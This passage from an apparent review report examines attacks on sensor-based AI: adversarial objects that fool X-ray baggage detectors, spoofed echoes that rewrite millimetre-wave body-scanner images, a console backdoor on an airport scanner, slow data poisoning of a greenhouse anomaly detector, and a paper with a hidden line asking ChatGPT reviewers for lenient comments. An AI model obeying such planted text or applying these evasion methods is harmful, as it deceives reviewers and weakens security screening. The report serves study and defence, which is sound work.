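The main test used OPIXray, a public set of 8,885 artificially composed bag images with five kinds of blade. The table gives each detector's mAP. DOAM and LIM are designed for X-ray images, and the other two are general-purpose detectors. The "plain objects" are similar objects that the attack program did not reshape.

| Detector | No attack | Plain objects | Calculated objects |
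|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 74.0 | 67.8 | 23.1 |
| LIM | 73.1 | 66.4 | 22.5 |
| SSD | 72.2 | 61.5 | 19.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.9 | 53.1 | 23.3 |

The middle column is a control, which the cassava experiments lacked. Plain objects lowered each detector's score by 6 to 12 points, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that such objects don't fool the detectors is only roughly right. Some of the damage comes from clutter that any traveller might pack, but most comes from the attack's calculations.

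The size of the item being detected also matters. On HiXray, a set of airport images showing everyday items such as phones and chargers, DOAM's score fell from 63.4 to 39.0. Its score for laptops fell only from 97.1 to 95.5, probably because a laptop fills so much of the image that a small object nearby changes little.

mAP counts a wrong label as a failure, but labeling a folding knife as a multi-tool matters little at a checkpoint, since an officer opens the bag either way. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of the attack that tried to make the detector detect nothing. This version lowered DOAM's mAP only to 38.8, but it raised the number of missed items from 1,274 to 1,632. The original attack was less dangerous despite producing a lower mAP, partly because it created confident false boxes, which would send the bag to be searched at a real checkpoint. For a buyer, the number of prohibited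 items a detector misses under attack, at the threshold the airport uses, is therefore a more useful measure than mAP.

The X-ray objects transferred between detectors much better than the cassava patches, which had almost no effect on a model other than the one they were calculated for. Objects made for the other three detectors lowered Faster R-CNN's score to between 28 and 30, nearly as low as the 23.3 from objects made for Faster R-CNN itself. DOAM held up better, scoring between 39 and 55. All four detectors were built on the same image network, VGG-16, with the same pretraining, which may explain part of the transfer. A manufacturer's private design could be less exposed, but outsiders can't tell from these results whether it is.

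### Eighty scans on a real machine

Liu and colleagues then made physical objects, packed them in boxes with ordinary belongings and sent them through a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports, producing 80 test images. The scanner's maker keeps its detection software secret, so the researchers ran the saved scans through detectors they had trained themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the maker's own software would have missed anything, although the paper's introduction describes a successful attack on a commercial inspection system.

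| Detector | No attack | Stored-image version | Best position | Small shifts and turns | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.4 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 51.0 | 76.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.4 | 27.2 | 24.7 | 57.4 | 75.6 |
| LIM | 96.2 | 29.6 | 29.5 | 51.4 | 77.3 |

In the best position, the physical objects did about as much harm as their simulated versions in stored images, whereas the robot-arm study found a large gap between simulation and reality. An X-ray scanner is easier to simulate than a camera in a room because it supplies its own beam and the bag passes through a closed tunnel. The researchers also fitted their formula on one scanner model and tested the objects on another, so the attack didn't depend on an exact match between machines.

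The loss depended on the objects' position. When they were shifted or turned slightly, the detectors recovered between a third and a half of it. With random placement, the loss shrank to between 15 and 20 points. Ordinary clutter might account for much of what remained, because plain objects had lowered scores by up to 12 points on stored images and the physical tests didn't include them for comparison. Bags tip over and their contents slide, so real cases fall between the last two columns more often than in the "best" one. Even so, an airport shouldn't leave a detector unsupervised if a few odd objects can lower its score from 91 to 76.

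Eighty images is also a small sample for four kinds of blade. In the best position, DOAM scored 66.3 on one kind and 3.5 on another, so the average could easily change with another batch of bags.

The study's test set may be its most lasting product. The researchers packed 210 boxes and scanned each one without an attack, then at four levels of attack severity. DOAM's mAP fell from 91.7 without an attack to 73.0, 50.1, 30.8 and 27.5 at the four levels. Anyone developing a detector can run it on these 1,050 images. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) lists the set among public data but compares ten detectors on six other sets, none of which contains attacks. The comparison includes newer transformer-based designs, so using the attack set could have shown whether they resist attacks better than the older designs from 2023.

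### Three countermeasures

Liu and colleagues' simplest defence was to add random coloured patches to half of the training images, so that the detector learned to ignore them. Their most effective defence was adversarial training on objects made by the attack, with different objects used for training and testing. The table compares detectors trained in each way with undefended ones.

| Detector | Stored, no attack | Stored, attacked | Physical, no attack | Physical, attacked |
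|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM, undefended | 74.0 | 23.1 | 91.4 | 33.2 |
| DOAM, trained with random patches | 73.9 | 46.7 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| SSD, undefended | 72.2 | 19.2 | not reported | not reported |
| SSD, trained on the attack's objects | 73.5 | 53.5 | 91.1 | 59.2 |

Neither defence noticeably harmed performance on ordinary bags, so a manufacturer would have little reason not to use one of them. By contrast, adversarial training considerably reduced the factory detector COBRA's accuracy on normal inputs. But neither defence restored the baggage detector to its normal performance, and it recovered less on physical scans than on stored images. Training on PGD images, in which every pixel is slightly altered, gave little protection against attacks that use objects. The filters in the baby-soother experiments had a similar weakness.

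The third countermeasure was a separate classifier that detects signs of an attack rather than knives. The researchers trained it on scans altered by an older method and tested it on scans altered by their own. It classified only 57% to 77% of the images correctly, and they conclude that it fails to generalise. However, its AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99, which means it scored nearly every attacked image above nearly every clean one. A badly placed threshold would explain both results. The classifier had learned a threshold that separated clean images from the old attack, and images altered by the new attack probably scored below that threshold but still above the clean images. An airport could set the threshold using only clean scans, by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate. The classifier therefore seems more promising than its accuracy suggests, although even an AUC of 0.98 could mean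 too many needless searches when thousands of bags are scanned every day.

Liu and colleagues don't describe an adaptive attack on any of the three. An attacker who knew about the extra classifier could include its score in the calculation and look for objects that fool both models. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that defences for detectors still lag behind those for classifiers, and that differences in data and measures make published results nearly impossible to compare.

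### How a body scanner turns echoes into a picture

The X-ray experiments misled the software that interprets the image, while the scanner's measurements stayed correct. A millimetre-wave body scanner can be attacked at an earlier stage, because it has to calculate its image from a large number of echoes.

The notation from the theory section still applies. Divide the scene into small points, and let x list how strongly each one reflects. The scanner takes a reading at each of many antenna positions, and

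y = Hx + a + e

where H follows from the distances between every antenna position and every point, e is noise, and a is anything an attacker adds. Each reading mixes echoes from the whole scene. The simplest way to separate them, called back-projection, takes one point at a time. It works out how much the echo from that point should have been delayed at each antenna position, undoes the delay and adds up all the readings. Echoes that really came from the point are now in step and reinforce each other, while echoes from elsewhere are out of step and mostly cancel. With 10,000 readings of equal strength, echoes in step add up to 10,000 units, but echoes at random typically add up to only about 100.

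In symbols, the picture is x̂ = H\*y, where H\* carries out this undoing and adding. Since it only adds, an attacker's signal passes through it separately:

x̂ = H\*(Hx + e) + H\*a

The scanner displays the sum of two images, the one it would have produced anyway and one made by the attacker. If the attacker's image is the negative of an object in the first, the object disappears. The threat-detection software then receives an image with nothing suspicious in it, so making the software more robust doesn't help. The officer is no better able to find the object, because the outline on the screen marks no area to check.

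### Ten reconstruction methods under attack

Dorje, Madden and colleagues tested this idea in April 2026 in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*. They made the whole calculation from echoes to image differentiable, so a program could work backwards from the image an attacker wants to the signal that would produce it.

The researchers tested the attack on ten reconstruction methods. Five were classical methods, such as back-projection, which follow from the physics. The other five were learned methods, in which a neural network trained on examples does some or all of the reconstruction. For each method, they used ten objects and ten false pictures, and the attacker tried either to blank out the object or to replace it with another. They measured the results by structural similarity, which compares the patterns in two images. The score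 is 1 when the images are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

On average, the reconstructed images had a similarity of 0.22 to the true image and 0.80 to the attacker's intended image. The 0.22 includes a third, cruder attack that sent random signals and had no intended image. Excluding that attack raises the average to 0.27, which doesn't change the conclusion. The individual results are more informative than the averages, particularly those from tests that strictly limited the attacker's power.

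| Attacker's aim | Reconstruction | Power limit | Similarity to the true image | Similarity to the attacker's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank out | Classical | No | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Blank out | Learned | No | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Blank out | Classical | Yes | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Blank out | Learned | Yes | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Replace | Classical | No | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Replace | Learned | No | 0.50 | 0.83 |
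| Replace | Classical | Yes | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Replace | Learned | Yes | 0.74 | 0.69 |

An attacker with limited power still controlled most of the pictures made by classical methods, but the pictures made by learned methods mostly still showed the object. The scores for replacement cover only the part of the picture that contains the object, so they aren't comparable with the scores for blanking out.

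Dorje and colleagues call the advantage of the learned methods surprising, since neural networks have a reputation for being easy to fool. One possible reason is that a network trained on pictures of objects tends to draw objects, so it is harder to push towards an empty scene. That would help against an attacker who wants to hide something, but in a scanner the same tendency could also add an object that isn't there or smooth away an unusual one. Some of the difference may come from the data and not from the method, because three of the five learned methods could work only on simulated echoes, the only data their developers had trained them on.

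### The distance between the simulation and a checkpoint

Dorje and colleagues carried out the attack in software. They used two inexpensive radar units to record real echoes from more than ten objects and about 40,000 examples of one unit's signal arriving at the other, then combined the recordings. They explain that low-cost hardware can't keep two units synchronised well enough for a live attack, and that a single high-resolution scan can take hours on their equipment. Even collecting the examples often took many attempts.

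The simulated attacker also knows the antenna positions, the timing and the transmitted signal, and can observe or reconstruct the echoes that the scanner receives. Dorje and colleagues consider this strong but realistic, because an adversary could buy the same model of scanner and study it. That would reveal the machine's design but not exactly how a particular passenger is standing during the scan, which an attacker would need to know to cancel an echo. Millimetre waves repeat every few millimetres, and a cancelling signal that arrives half a cycle late strengthens the echo instead. The attacker would have to get the timing right for thousands of readings while the passenger breathes and sways, whereas the test objects stayed still.

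The scanned objects also had no body behind them. Blanking out a passenger would produce a picture of an empty booth, which should make any operator repeat the scan. The attacker would need to replace the object in the picture with plausible skin, which is a harder version of the replacement attack. The random signals needed much more power and left little recognisable in the classical pictures. If somebody notices the spoiled picture, such an attack is closer to jamming than to an integrity attack. The study involved no threat-detection software or officers, so it measured how much the pictures changed but not how many threats a checkpoint would miss.

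In the study's simulations, high-resolution imaging did not by itself protect the classical methods against false signals once the attacker could control every reading. Some earlier work had suggested that it might, since an attacker has so many readings to imitate. A real scanner is protected by the difficulty of gaining that control, which a designer can increase. Dorje and colleagues suggest varying or authenticating the transmitted signal so that nobody can prepare a match for it, checking the echoes for inconsistencies between antenna positions, comparing the result with a second sensor, and training the reconstruction on attacks. They tested none of these. The first resembles the random silences that Shoukry and colleagues proposed for radar, and it would suit a scanner for the same reason. The obvious next step would be to test real hardware, since the best-known evaluation of a real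 body scanner, from 2014, examined an X-ray machine and not this technology.

### What a second energy or a second view would add

Dual-energy scanning did not stop the X-ray attack in the *X-Adv* experiments. Cani and colleagues list all three of the image sets used as dual-energy, so the detectors already had colours that distinguish types of material. A second energy limits the attacker's choice of object but can't expose the object as false, because the object is real and the scanner measures it correctly.

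Dual energy helps software that identifies materials more than software that recognises shapes. A director at Smiths Detection told Bahic that the company combines learned models, which recognise the shapes of prohibited items, with more conventional algorithms that estimate density and effective atomic number to find explosives. *X-Adv* attacked only the learned models, so its results concern blades and everyday items and provide little evidence about how well a scanner would find explosives under attack.

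A second view is more promising. Human inspectors commonly use views from above and from the side, because an item that overlaps with others in one view may be clear in the other. A calculated object also has a different outline from each direction. Small turns weakened the attack considerably, and a side view amounts to a turn of 90 degrees. An attacker who knew that the scanner had two views could calculate an object for both, but none of these studies tested this.

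The benefit of a second view also depends on how the software uses it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-view X-ray Detection*, collected 146,997 pairs of images from transport hubs and added a second view to seven detectors. The overall score rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Nearly all of the gain came from umbrellas, where one detector improved by 25 points. Nine of the twelve categories showed no change, because the system uses the second view only for a few difficult items and relies on the main view for the rest. With such software, an attacker would have to fool only the main view for most items.

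Tao and colleagues' system keeps a detection if either view produces it. Extending this rule to every item would force an attacker to defeat both views, but it would also cause more false alarms. If each view independently flags 5% of harmless bags, the two together flag 9.75%, so a thousand harmless bags lead to about 98 needless searches instead of the 50 from a single view.

Comparing the two views requires fewer resources. In these scanners, an object's position along the belt in one image determines its position along the belt in the other. If the software finds a knife from above and nothing at the matching position from the side, at least one result is wrong, and an officer can look at that bag. This check is the baggage version of the residual test and has the same limit, because it raises no alarm when both views are wrong in the same way. In *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?*,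 Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025) present a model and data that could be used to build such a check. They trained the model to describe the view from above, then the side view, and then to draw a conclusion from both. Half of their 45,613 image pairs contain substantially overlapping objects, so the training covers the cases that matter most. The test questions cover hidden and overlapping items, but none of the images contains an attack.

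CT does the most to separate objects that overlap in a flat image, so software can examine a knife without its surroundings. This should make attacks that disturb the image around an item much less effective. They might still work to some extent, because a neural network that reads 3-D images also has gradients an attacker could use, and an object with a calculated shape keeps that shape in three dimensions. Neither *X-Adv* nor the dual-view studies used CT. Cani and colleagues write that most scanners in operation still produce flat images, since CT is slower and much more expensive, and more than half of the CT machines planned for US checkpoints were still not in place in September 2025. The 2023 results therefore don't cover the newest equipment, but they remain relevant to much of what airports use.

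### When the scanner changes

A detector can lose accuracy without any attack when an airport changes its scanners. Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-ray*, measured this on EDS, a set of 14,219 images from three scanners. They trained a detector on images from one scanner and tested it on images from another, for all six combinations. The average mAP was 40.2 overall and 16.5 for knives. They describe the differences between the scanners' images as invisible to human observers, so an officer would have no visual warning that accuracy might fall.

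They then adapted the detector using unlabelled images from the new scanner. A "teacher" copy of the model predicts what each image contains, and a "student" copy learns to give the same answers on a distorted version of the image. With the same image network, the average rose to 56.4 and the score for knives to 41.4, but the score for umbrellas fell from 85.2 to 77.1. Switching to a newer, transformer-based network raised the average to about 72.5. Heidari and colleagues don't give scores for detectors tested on the scanner they were trained on, so it is impossible to say how much of the original weakness came from the change of scanner and how much from the older network.

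On these figures, a detector that has just moved to an unfamiliar scanner may perform nearly as badly as one under attack, so a sudden rise in missed test items is weak evidence of an attack. The adaptation also creates a new risk, because the detector learns from whatever bags pass through the new machine, nobody checks the labels, and travellers choose what the bags contain. Heidari and colleagues did not examine whether someone could poison a detector this way, and the question remains open.

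The robustness claims in *CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) are harder to use. The paper reports a detector that keeps most of its accuracy on unfamiliar data, with an mAP of 93.9 on the dataset it was trained on and 81.7 on HiXray. But the training set labels guns, knives and tools, while HiXray labels mostly electronics and liquids, and the paper doesn't explain how one model can score so well on items it never learned. Its "dual-energy" inputs are ordinary colour images split into channels. The text also includes a sentence asking for lenient comments if a reviewer uploads it to ChatGPT. The paper cites *X-Adv* as a reason to want robust detectors but reports no test against it or any other attack.

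### Officers and hand searches

Liu and colleagues informed two suppliers of inspection systems and an airport checkpoint of their results, and they stress that a real smuggler would still have to get past human inspectors. It is reasonable to expect inspectors to be an obstacle, since the knife remains visible in every attacked image and unfamiliar objects beside it might attract attention. They didn't test this by showing the images to trained officers, though the experiment would have been fairly cheap. Officers also get tired, and those who have learned to trust the software may look less carefully at a bag it has passed.

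Human review would offer no protection under the alarm-only viewing that Smiths Detection described to Bahic, because no officer would see the attacked image. An airport that adopts this arrangement could keep some of the benefit by also sending officers a random sample of unflagged bags.

An attack that prevents an alarm also prevents the hand search that the alarm would have triggered. Random searches can still find the hidden item, because neither an object designed to fool the software nor a false echo affects which passenger the officer picks. If officers open one in 20 unflagged bags at random, a smuggler whose attack always fools the software still has a 5% chance of being searched on each trip, and about a 40% chance of being searched at least once in ten trips.

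## Tests of real equipment and records of incidents

Researchers rarely get to test the equipment that airports and farms buy, because manufacturers keep their software secret, as *X-Adv* reports. A few security researchers have tested such equipment by buying a machine or working with its maker. Solar storms have also provided unplanned evidence of how bad position data affect working farms.

### A body scanner bought on eBay

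The Rapiscan Secure 1000 screened passengers at US airports from 2009 to 2013. It swept a narrow X-ray beam over the body, measured the X-rays that bounced back and showed the image to an officer, who looked for weapons. It used no AI. A US government facility in Europe auctioned an unused one in 2012, and Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues (2014) bought it on eBay. Their paper, *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, was the first independent security evaluation of such a machine.

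The scanner worked well against people who did not try to evade it, showing their guns, knives and blocks of explosive in the image. The researchers then acted as an adaptive attacker who knew how the machine worked and could run test scans, and they got firearms, knives, simulated plastic explosive and detonators past it. Before publishing, they reported their findings to Rapiscan and the Department of Homeland Security and removed some details. They also suggested changes in procedure, such as adding a metal detector, that would reduce the risk but not remove it.

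Keeping the Secure 1000's design secret had not protected it, because outsiders had already worked out some of its weaknesses from public information, and the researchers confirmed them. Access to a machine mattered more, because the items the researchers tried to hide often showed up in the scan at first, and they could hide one reliably only after repeated trials. An attacker with no scanner to practise on would run a real risk of failing. But a second Secure 1000 stayed on sale on eBay for months, and stricter sales rules might not stop a determined attacker because security staff always have some access.

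Earlier official evaluations had missed these problems because they did not test against attackers who adapted. Sandia National Laboratories tested a prototype in 1991, and Mowery and colleagues got broadly similar results under the same conditions. Sandia's measurements were sound but covered only people who did not try to beat the machine. Sandia did recommend an extra scan to find certain items, but TSA's procedures appear to have omitted it. A later inspector general's report on TSA's use of the scanner didn't consider attackers either. The agencies heavily redacted the studies they published, which made it hard for outsiders to point out what the tests had left out.

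The researchers also wrote software for the operator's console, which was an ordinary PC. The software checked each scan for a prearranged sign and, when it found one, showed the officer a harmless stored image instead of the real one. This worked like a backdoor in a trained model, because the scanner worked normally for every other passenger. An attacker would first have to install the software on the console, which makes this less practical than hiding an item from the X-rays.

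The circuit board that controls the X-ray tube resisted attack much better. Its program was under 32 kilobytes and accepted only a few simple commands, and the researchers found no way to take it over from the console. They warn that newer equipment tends to lose this protection because it has more software and more network connections.

Millimetre-wave scanners have since replaced the Secure 1000 at US checkpoints. Mowery and colleagues did not test one, and they expect many of their results not to apply directly because the physics is different. The console attack would transfer more easily, because the newer scanners show officers a marked outline instead of an image, and tampered software would only have to leave out the marks. Dorje and colleagues later attacked millimetre-wave imaging, but only in software, not on a commercial scanner.

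### Flaws in tractors and steering kits

Farm equipment is easier to obtain than a checkpoint scanner. The security firm Limes Security examined the AT2, a kit made by FJDynamics that adds automatic steering to a tractor. FJDynamics' own *External Penetration Testing Vulnerability Remediation Report* (2025) lists 11 flaws and rates three as severe. One of the three let an outsider read the positions of other customers' devices and send them commands. A flaw rated one level lower could let someone within Bluetooth range take control of the device and possibly interfere with the steering. Press coverage listed on *Talks & Presentations*, the web page of project researcher f0rw4rd, reports more than 46,000 affected tractors.

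FJDynamics planned to secure its servers by July 23, 2025 and released new versions of its app five days later. Each owner has to install the update, so some tractors may have stayed exposed longer. The instructions warn that automatic steering may misbehave after the update unless the owner cuts the power for 30 seconds, so a farmer whose tractor wandered that week could have blamed the update rather than suspecting an attack.

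The flaws show what an intruder could reach, but the report does not describe a test in which anyone falsified a tractor's position to steer it off its line. An intruder with this much control might not need to deceive the sensors, because sending the tractor a false command would be simpler.

Researchers have found weaknesses in larger brands too. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a researcher known as Sick Codes gained full control of the touchscreen computers on several John Deere models and presented the work at a 2022 conference. Some manufacturers now invite this kind of hacking. WGLT's *College students hacked into tractors. Manufacturers wanted them to do it* (2025) describes a weeklong event in Iowa where about two dozen students learned to connect to the electronic controllers of real tractors.

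*The Cybersecurity and Operational Resiliency Challenges in Agriculture* (Riashy, 2026) is a broader overview by a consultant at the security company NCC Group, which published it. Riashy spent eight years helping a large manufacturer secure its machines, including through penetration testing, but the paper contains no test results. Riashy writes that farm machines often stay in service for 20 to 40 years and that many never receive a software update, so a flaw found this year may remain for decades. The controllers inside many of these machines also accept messages without checking who sent them, so a device that gets onto a machine's internal network can imitate a sensor.

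Riashy also writes that spoofed satellite signals are already present in the field, but gives no case, date or place. Other facts in the paper need checking too. Riashy dates a ransomware attack on the Iowa grain cooperative NEW Cooperative to 2018, while Kulkarni and colleagues date it to September 2021, based on press reports from the time.

### What a tampered fertiliser applicator might cost

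Freyhof, Grispos and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment*, estimate the cost of one kind of farm attack. Their case study is hypothetical and involved no tampering with a real machine. The field is 100 acres of corn in Saunders County, Nebraska, divided into one-acre zones. Corn sells for $7.53 a bushel and nitrogen costs $1.10 a pound. The farmer applies a quarter of the nitrogen at planting and the rest during the season, and the attacker changes only the in-season amounts.

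The recommended nitrogen for each acre, in pounds, comes from a formula that Nebraska's farm advisers use:

N = (35 + 1.2Y − 8S − 0.14YM) × 0.926 × 0.95

Y is the expected yield in bushels, S the nitrate in the soil in parts per million, and M the percentage of organic matter. The last two factors adjust for prices and the timing of applications. A zone with an expected yield of 175 bushels, 3.1 parts per million of nitrate and 2.2% organic matter needs about 146 pounds of nitrogen. To find the effect of an attack, the researchers ran the formula backwards to calculate each zone's yield from the nitrogen it actually received. They didn't let any yield fall below 100 bushels or rise more than 30 bushels above the expected yield.

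| Scenario | In-season nitrogen (lb) | Corn (bushels) | Revenue minus fertiliser | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11,069 | 16,983 | $111,647 | none |
| Rates changed in scattered zones | 11,093 | 15,243 | $98,518 | $13,129 |
| Most of the field short, the rest overdosed | 11,044 | 12,692 | $79,363 | $32,284 |
| Rates changed in strips | 11,106 | 15,061 | $97,134 | $14,513 |

The total amount of nitrogen changes by at most 37 pounds, or about a third of one percent, so a farmer who compared the fertiliser used with the fertiliser ordered would see nothing wrong. Freyhof and colleagues point out that the cab display might also look normal if the attacker controlled it, and the first sign of the attack could be a poor harvest.

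The dollar figures are less reliable. In the worst scenario, the example zone loses about a third of its nitrogen and its yield drops from 175 bushels to about 113. In the model, the same zone would still produce 100 bushels with no fertiliser, so nearly all of the possible damage comes from the first third of the cut. Real corn usually gains less from each additional pound of nitrogen, so the model probably overstates the loss in the underfed zones, though it may also overstate the extra corn in the overfed ones. The dollar loss also depends on the price of corn, and at $4 a bushel the worst scenario would cost about $17,000. The study's "profit" subtracts only the cost of fertiliser, so the same loss would take a larger share of what the farmer really earns.

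The attacker in this study changes the commands to the applicator and leaves the sensor data alone. False position data could have a similar effect on a machine that follows a map, since each zone would receive the dose meant for another.

### A list of threats to indoor farms

Greenhouses and vertical farms depend on sensors more than fields do, because software controls the air, water and light. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) examines one company's control platform, which runs in more than 30 commercial facilities, part by part and lists 123 possible threats. Vakhnovskyi scored each threat on five qualities, such as the damage it would do and how easily an attacker could repeat it, and rated 47 as critical. Nobody carried out the attacks. Vakhnovskyi's firm shares the platform's name, which probably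 explains the detailed access and means the scores are not independent.

Several of the threats are integrity attacks in the strict sense. A carbon dioxide sensor that reads too low would make the controller release more gas, which in a sealed room could endanger workers as well as plants. The anomaly detector retrains regularly to keep up with crop growth and the seasons, so an attacker could shift the readings slowly over several weeks until the detector accepted dangerous conditions as normal. This form of data poisoning needs no access to the training files, because the detector's training data comes from the sensors.

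The damage could come much sooner than in a cornfield. Vakhnovskyi estimates that high humidity can cause a mould outbreak within two or three days, and that plants whose roots hang in mist begin to fail within minutes of losing water. These times apply to any failure of the controls, so growers can check them against ordinary breakdowns.

### Solar storms as an accidental experiment

On the weekend of May 10, 2024, a solar storm disturbed satellite positioning across the American Midwest in the middle of corn planting. Charged particles from the sun disrupt the upper atmosphere, which can distort or block satellite signals passing through it. Farmers told researchers that their tractors had veered 10 to 20 metres off course or lost their position completely, according to NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*. Ten to 20 metres is about 20 to 40 rows of corn at 20-inch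 spacing.

The storm therefore caused both missing positions, as jamming does, and false ones, as spoofing does. A tractor with no position stops or hands over to the driver, so the effect is mainly delay, which can still be expensive in a short planting season. MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026) quotes an average loss of $17,000 for each affected farm in the High Plains. One Minnesota farmer told the station that her John Deere had no manual setting for planting.

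A false position can do harm long after the signal recovers, because the machine saves it as a record of where it planted. Agriculture Dive reported that LandMark Equipment, a John Deere dealer, warned customers about this during the storm. Deere's AutoPath software uses the record of one pass to guide later ones, and LandMark expected that for several months the rows wouldn't be where the software placed them. A farmer spraying in June could have driven over the crop because of an error made in May, even though the satellites were working properly again. After a spoofing attack, too, restoring the genuine signal would not correct maps made while the signal was false.

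Estimates of the outage's total cost differ widely. High Plains Journal's *Could last year’s Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* (2025) gives an "assumed" $565 million for Midwestern crop producers, while MPR News puts the cost at over $1 billion. Calculations by Griffin, the Kansas State University economist whom both outlets consulted, vary greatly with the assumptions. One scenario, in which planters stand idle for four hours on three-quarters of the farms that use precision equipment and corn is $4 a bushel, produces totals of $282 million, $988 million and $1.7 billion. These totals come from a model rather than from losses farmers reported, but they suggest that a few hours of regional disruption at the wrong time could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

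A second severe storm, in November 2025, caused GPS errors of more than 10 metres in regions where the upper atmosphere is normally calm, according to a study in *Geophysical Research Letters* cited by The Map Room's *A Severe Geomagnetic Storm’s Extensive Disruption of GPS*. AgWeb's *Why the Northern Lights Are More Like Caution Lights to Farmers*, apparently written during the same storm, reports interruptions to tillage and fertiliser work. Most of the regular harvest was probably over by then, so the time of year seems to have mattered at least as much as the size of the error.

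An attacker would only partly reproduce these conditions. A solar storm affects a whole region, while a transmitter on the ground reaches a limited area. Storm errors also tend to be erratic, and a driver notices when a tractor suddenly swerves. A careful spoofer would shift the reported position slowly and might aim for an error of one row, which is harder to see from the cab.

Farmers had trouble identifying even the storm. MPR News reports that many suspected a mechanical fault until they talked to friends. Griffin has since advised growers to check the US government's space weather chart, according to High Plains Journal. If the chart shows a severe storm, the storm is probably the cause. If it doesn't, the problem is probably local and the farmer should call the dealer. This advice is sensible for ordinary faults, but during a local attack the chart would look calm and the farmer would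 call the dealer about a working receiver.

Deliberate interference with satellite signals is common in some places, including parts of Finland near the Russian border. Finnish farmers and foresters have suffered GPS disruption, according to an Agriland headline that appears in RNT Foundation's *November 2025 geomagnetic superstorm 30 ft GPS errors (farming impacts)*. "Disruption" could mean jamming or spoofing. Jamming is more likely when people notice at once that their guidance has stopped, although clumsy spoofing can also make a receiver lose its position. Farmers can resume work when a jammed signal returns, but after spoofing they also have to check the work and maps from the affected hours.

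### Thirty incidents and one precedent

Kulkarni and colleagues collected 30 publicly documented cyber incidents that occurred in food, agriculture and retail between July 2011 and April 2023, and summarized them in a table.

| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Ransomware | 17 |
| Data breach | 5 |
| Other malicious software | 3 |
| Websites or services flooded with traffic | 2 |
| Unspecified cyberattack | 2 |
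| Software flaws reported by a researcher | 1 |

None of the 30 descriptions mentions falsified sensor data. The closest case is an April 2023 attack on water controllers in the Jordan Valley, which caused a loss of availability by disabling irrigation equipment for a day. A 2014 breach at Monsanto affected about 1,300 customers of its planting-equipment division, but the intruders obtained customer and employee information and didn't alter any planting.

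Finding no attacks with false sensor data among 30 incidents is limited evidence that such attacks are rare. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all attacks on the sector, the true share could be nearly 10%, because at that rate a sample of 30 would include none about one time in twenty. The sample is also far from random. Kulkarni and colleagues note that organisations often prefer not to report incidents, and they cite 397 security incidents in the sector that Verizon recorded between 2015 and 2023. Several of the best-documented cases, such as the theft of card details from Target, have nothing to do with farming. The review also includes only attacks launched "from cyberspace", which excludes attacks made from the edge of a field with a laser or radio transmitter.

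The best-known case of falsified readings comes from another industry, uranium enrichment. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. It used the replay attack described in the theory section, recording readings from normal operation and playing them back during the sabotage so that operators' screens showed nothing unusual. According to Vakhnovskyi, the attack destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

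Stuxnet deceived people and conventional control software, not a learned model. Its creators, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, had vast resources and detailed knowledge of a single plant. The attack proves that someone can falsify industrial readings long enough to do serious physical damage, but it doesn't show that a smuggler or a dishonest supplier could. A security firm in Belarus discovered the software while investigating a customer's computers that kept restarting, not by noticing false readings.

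### Whether silence means safety

None of the incidents described here is a confirmed attack on sensor-based AI at an airport, on a farm or in a factory. For farms, this finding is based mainly on the review by Kulkarni and colleagues, whose coverage ends in April 2023 and doesn't include airports or most factories.

Real attacks are probably rare. Criminals mostly want money, and ransomware brings it in directly. The meat company JBS paid an $11 million ransom in 2021, and Vakhnovskyi cites 265 ransomware attacks on food and agriculture in 2025, more than double the number in 2023. An extortionist who falsified a sprayer's data would have to tell the farmer about the attack and convince them it was real before getting paid. Judging by the Secure 1000 tests, attackers who can't practise on the equipment also tend to fail at first, so frequent attempts should have led to some arrests. But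 police who find a knife on a traveller may have no reason to ask whether the traveller tried to deceive the scanner, and would record the case as ordinary smuggling.

There are also strong reasons to expect that some attacks go unreported. Ransomware victims receive a demand for money, while a successful integrity attack looks like a bad season, a faulty receiver or a poor batch of parts. Farmers recognised the effects of the May 2024 geomagnetic storm by talking to others who had the same trouble, but a farmer whose field was the only one attacked would find nobody else with the problem. An airport usually doesn't learn that its scanner missed a weapon unless someone finds the weapon later, although seeded tests can help to estimate how often the scanner misses.

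The number of reports also depends on how hard people look for problems. Vakhnovskyi surveyed ten suppliers of control systems for indoor farms and found one published software vulnerability in total, while suppliers of similar systems for ordinary buildings have hundreds. Vakhnovskyi attributes the gap to a lack of scrutiny rather than better products, which is plausible because the two industries share some communication protocols.

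A rough calculation shows how strongly the lack of public reports counts against past attacks. Assume, for illustration only, that victims recognise and publish one successful attack in 50. The chance that 50 attacks would leave no public record is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For 500 attacks, it is about 0.004%. On this assumption, the lack of reports is good evidence against hundreds of successful attacks but poor evidence against a few dozen. If victims recognised only one attack in 1,000, even 500 attacks would probably leave no record.

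Investigators may struggle to determine whether a reported attack took place. Freyhof and colleagues point out that standard guidance for computer incidents is to isolate the affected system, power it down and copy its data, but it is unclear what data a farm machine keeps after it is turned off, or whether the usual copying tools work on it. If the machine is rented, it is also unclear whether the farmer, the manufacturer or the rental company should investigate.

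## Detection by checking signals and comparing sensors

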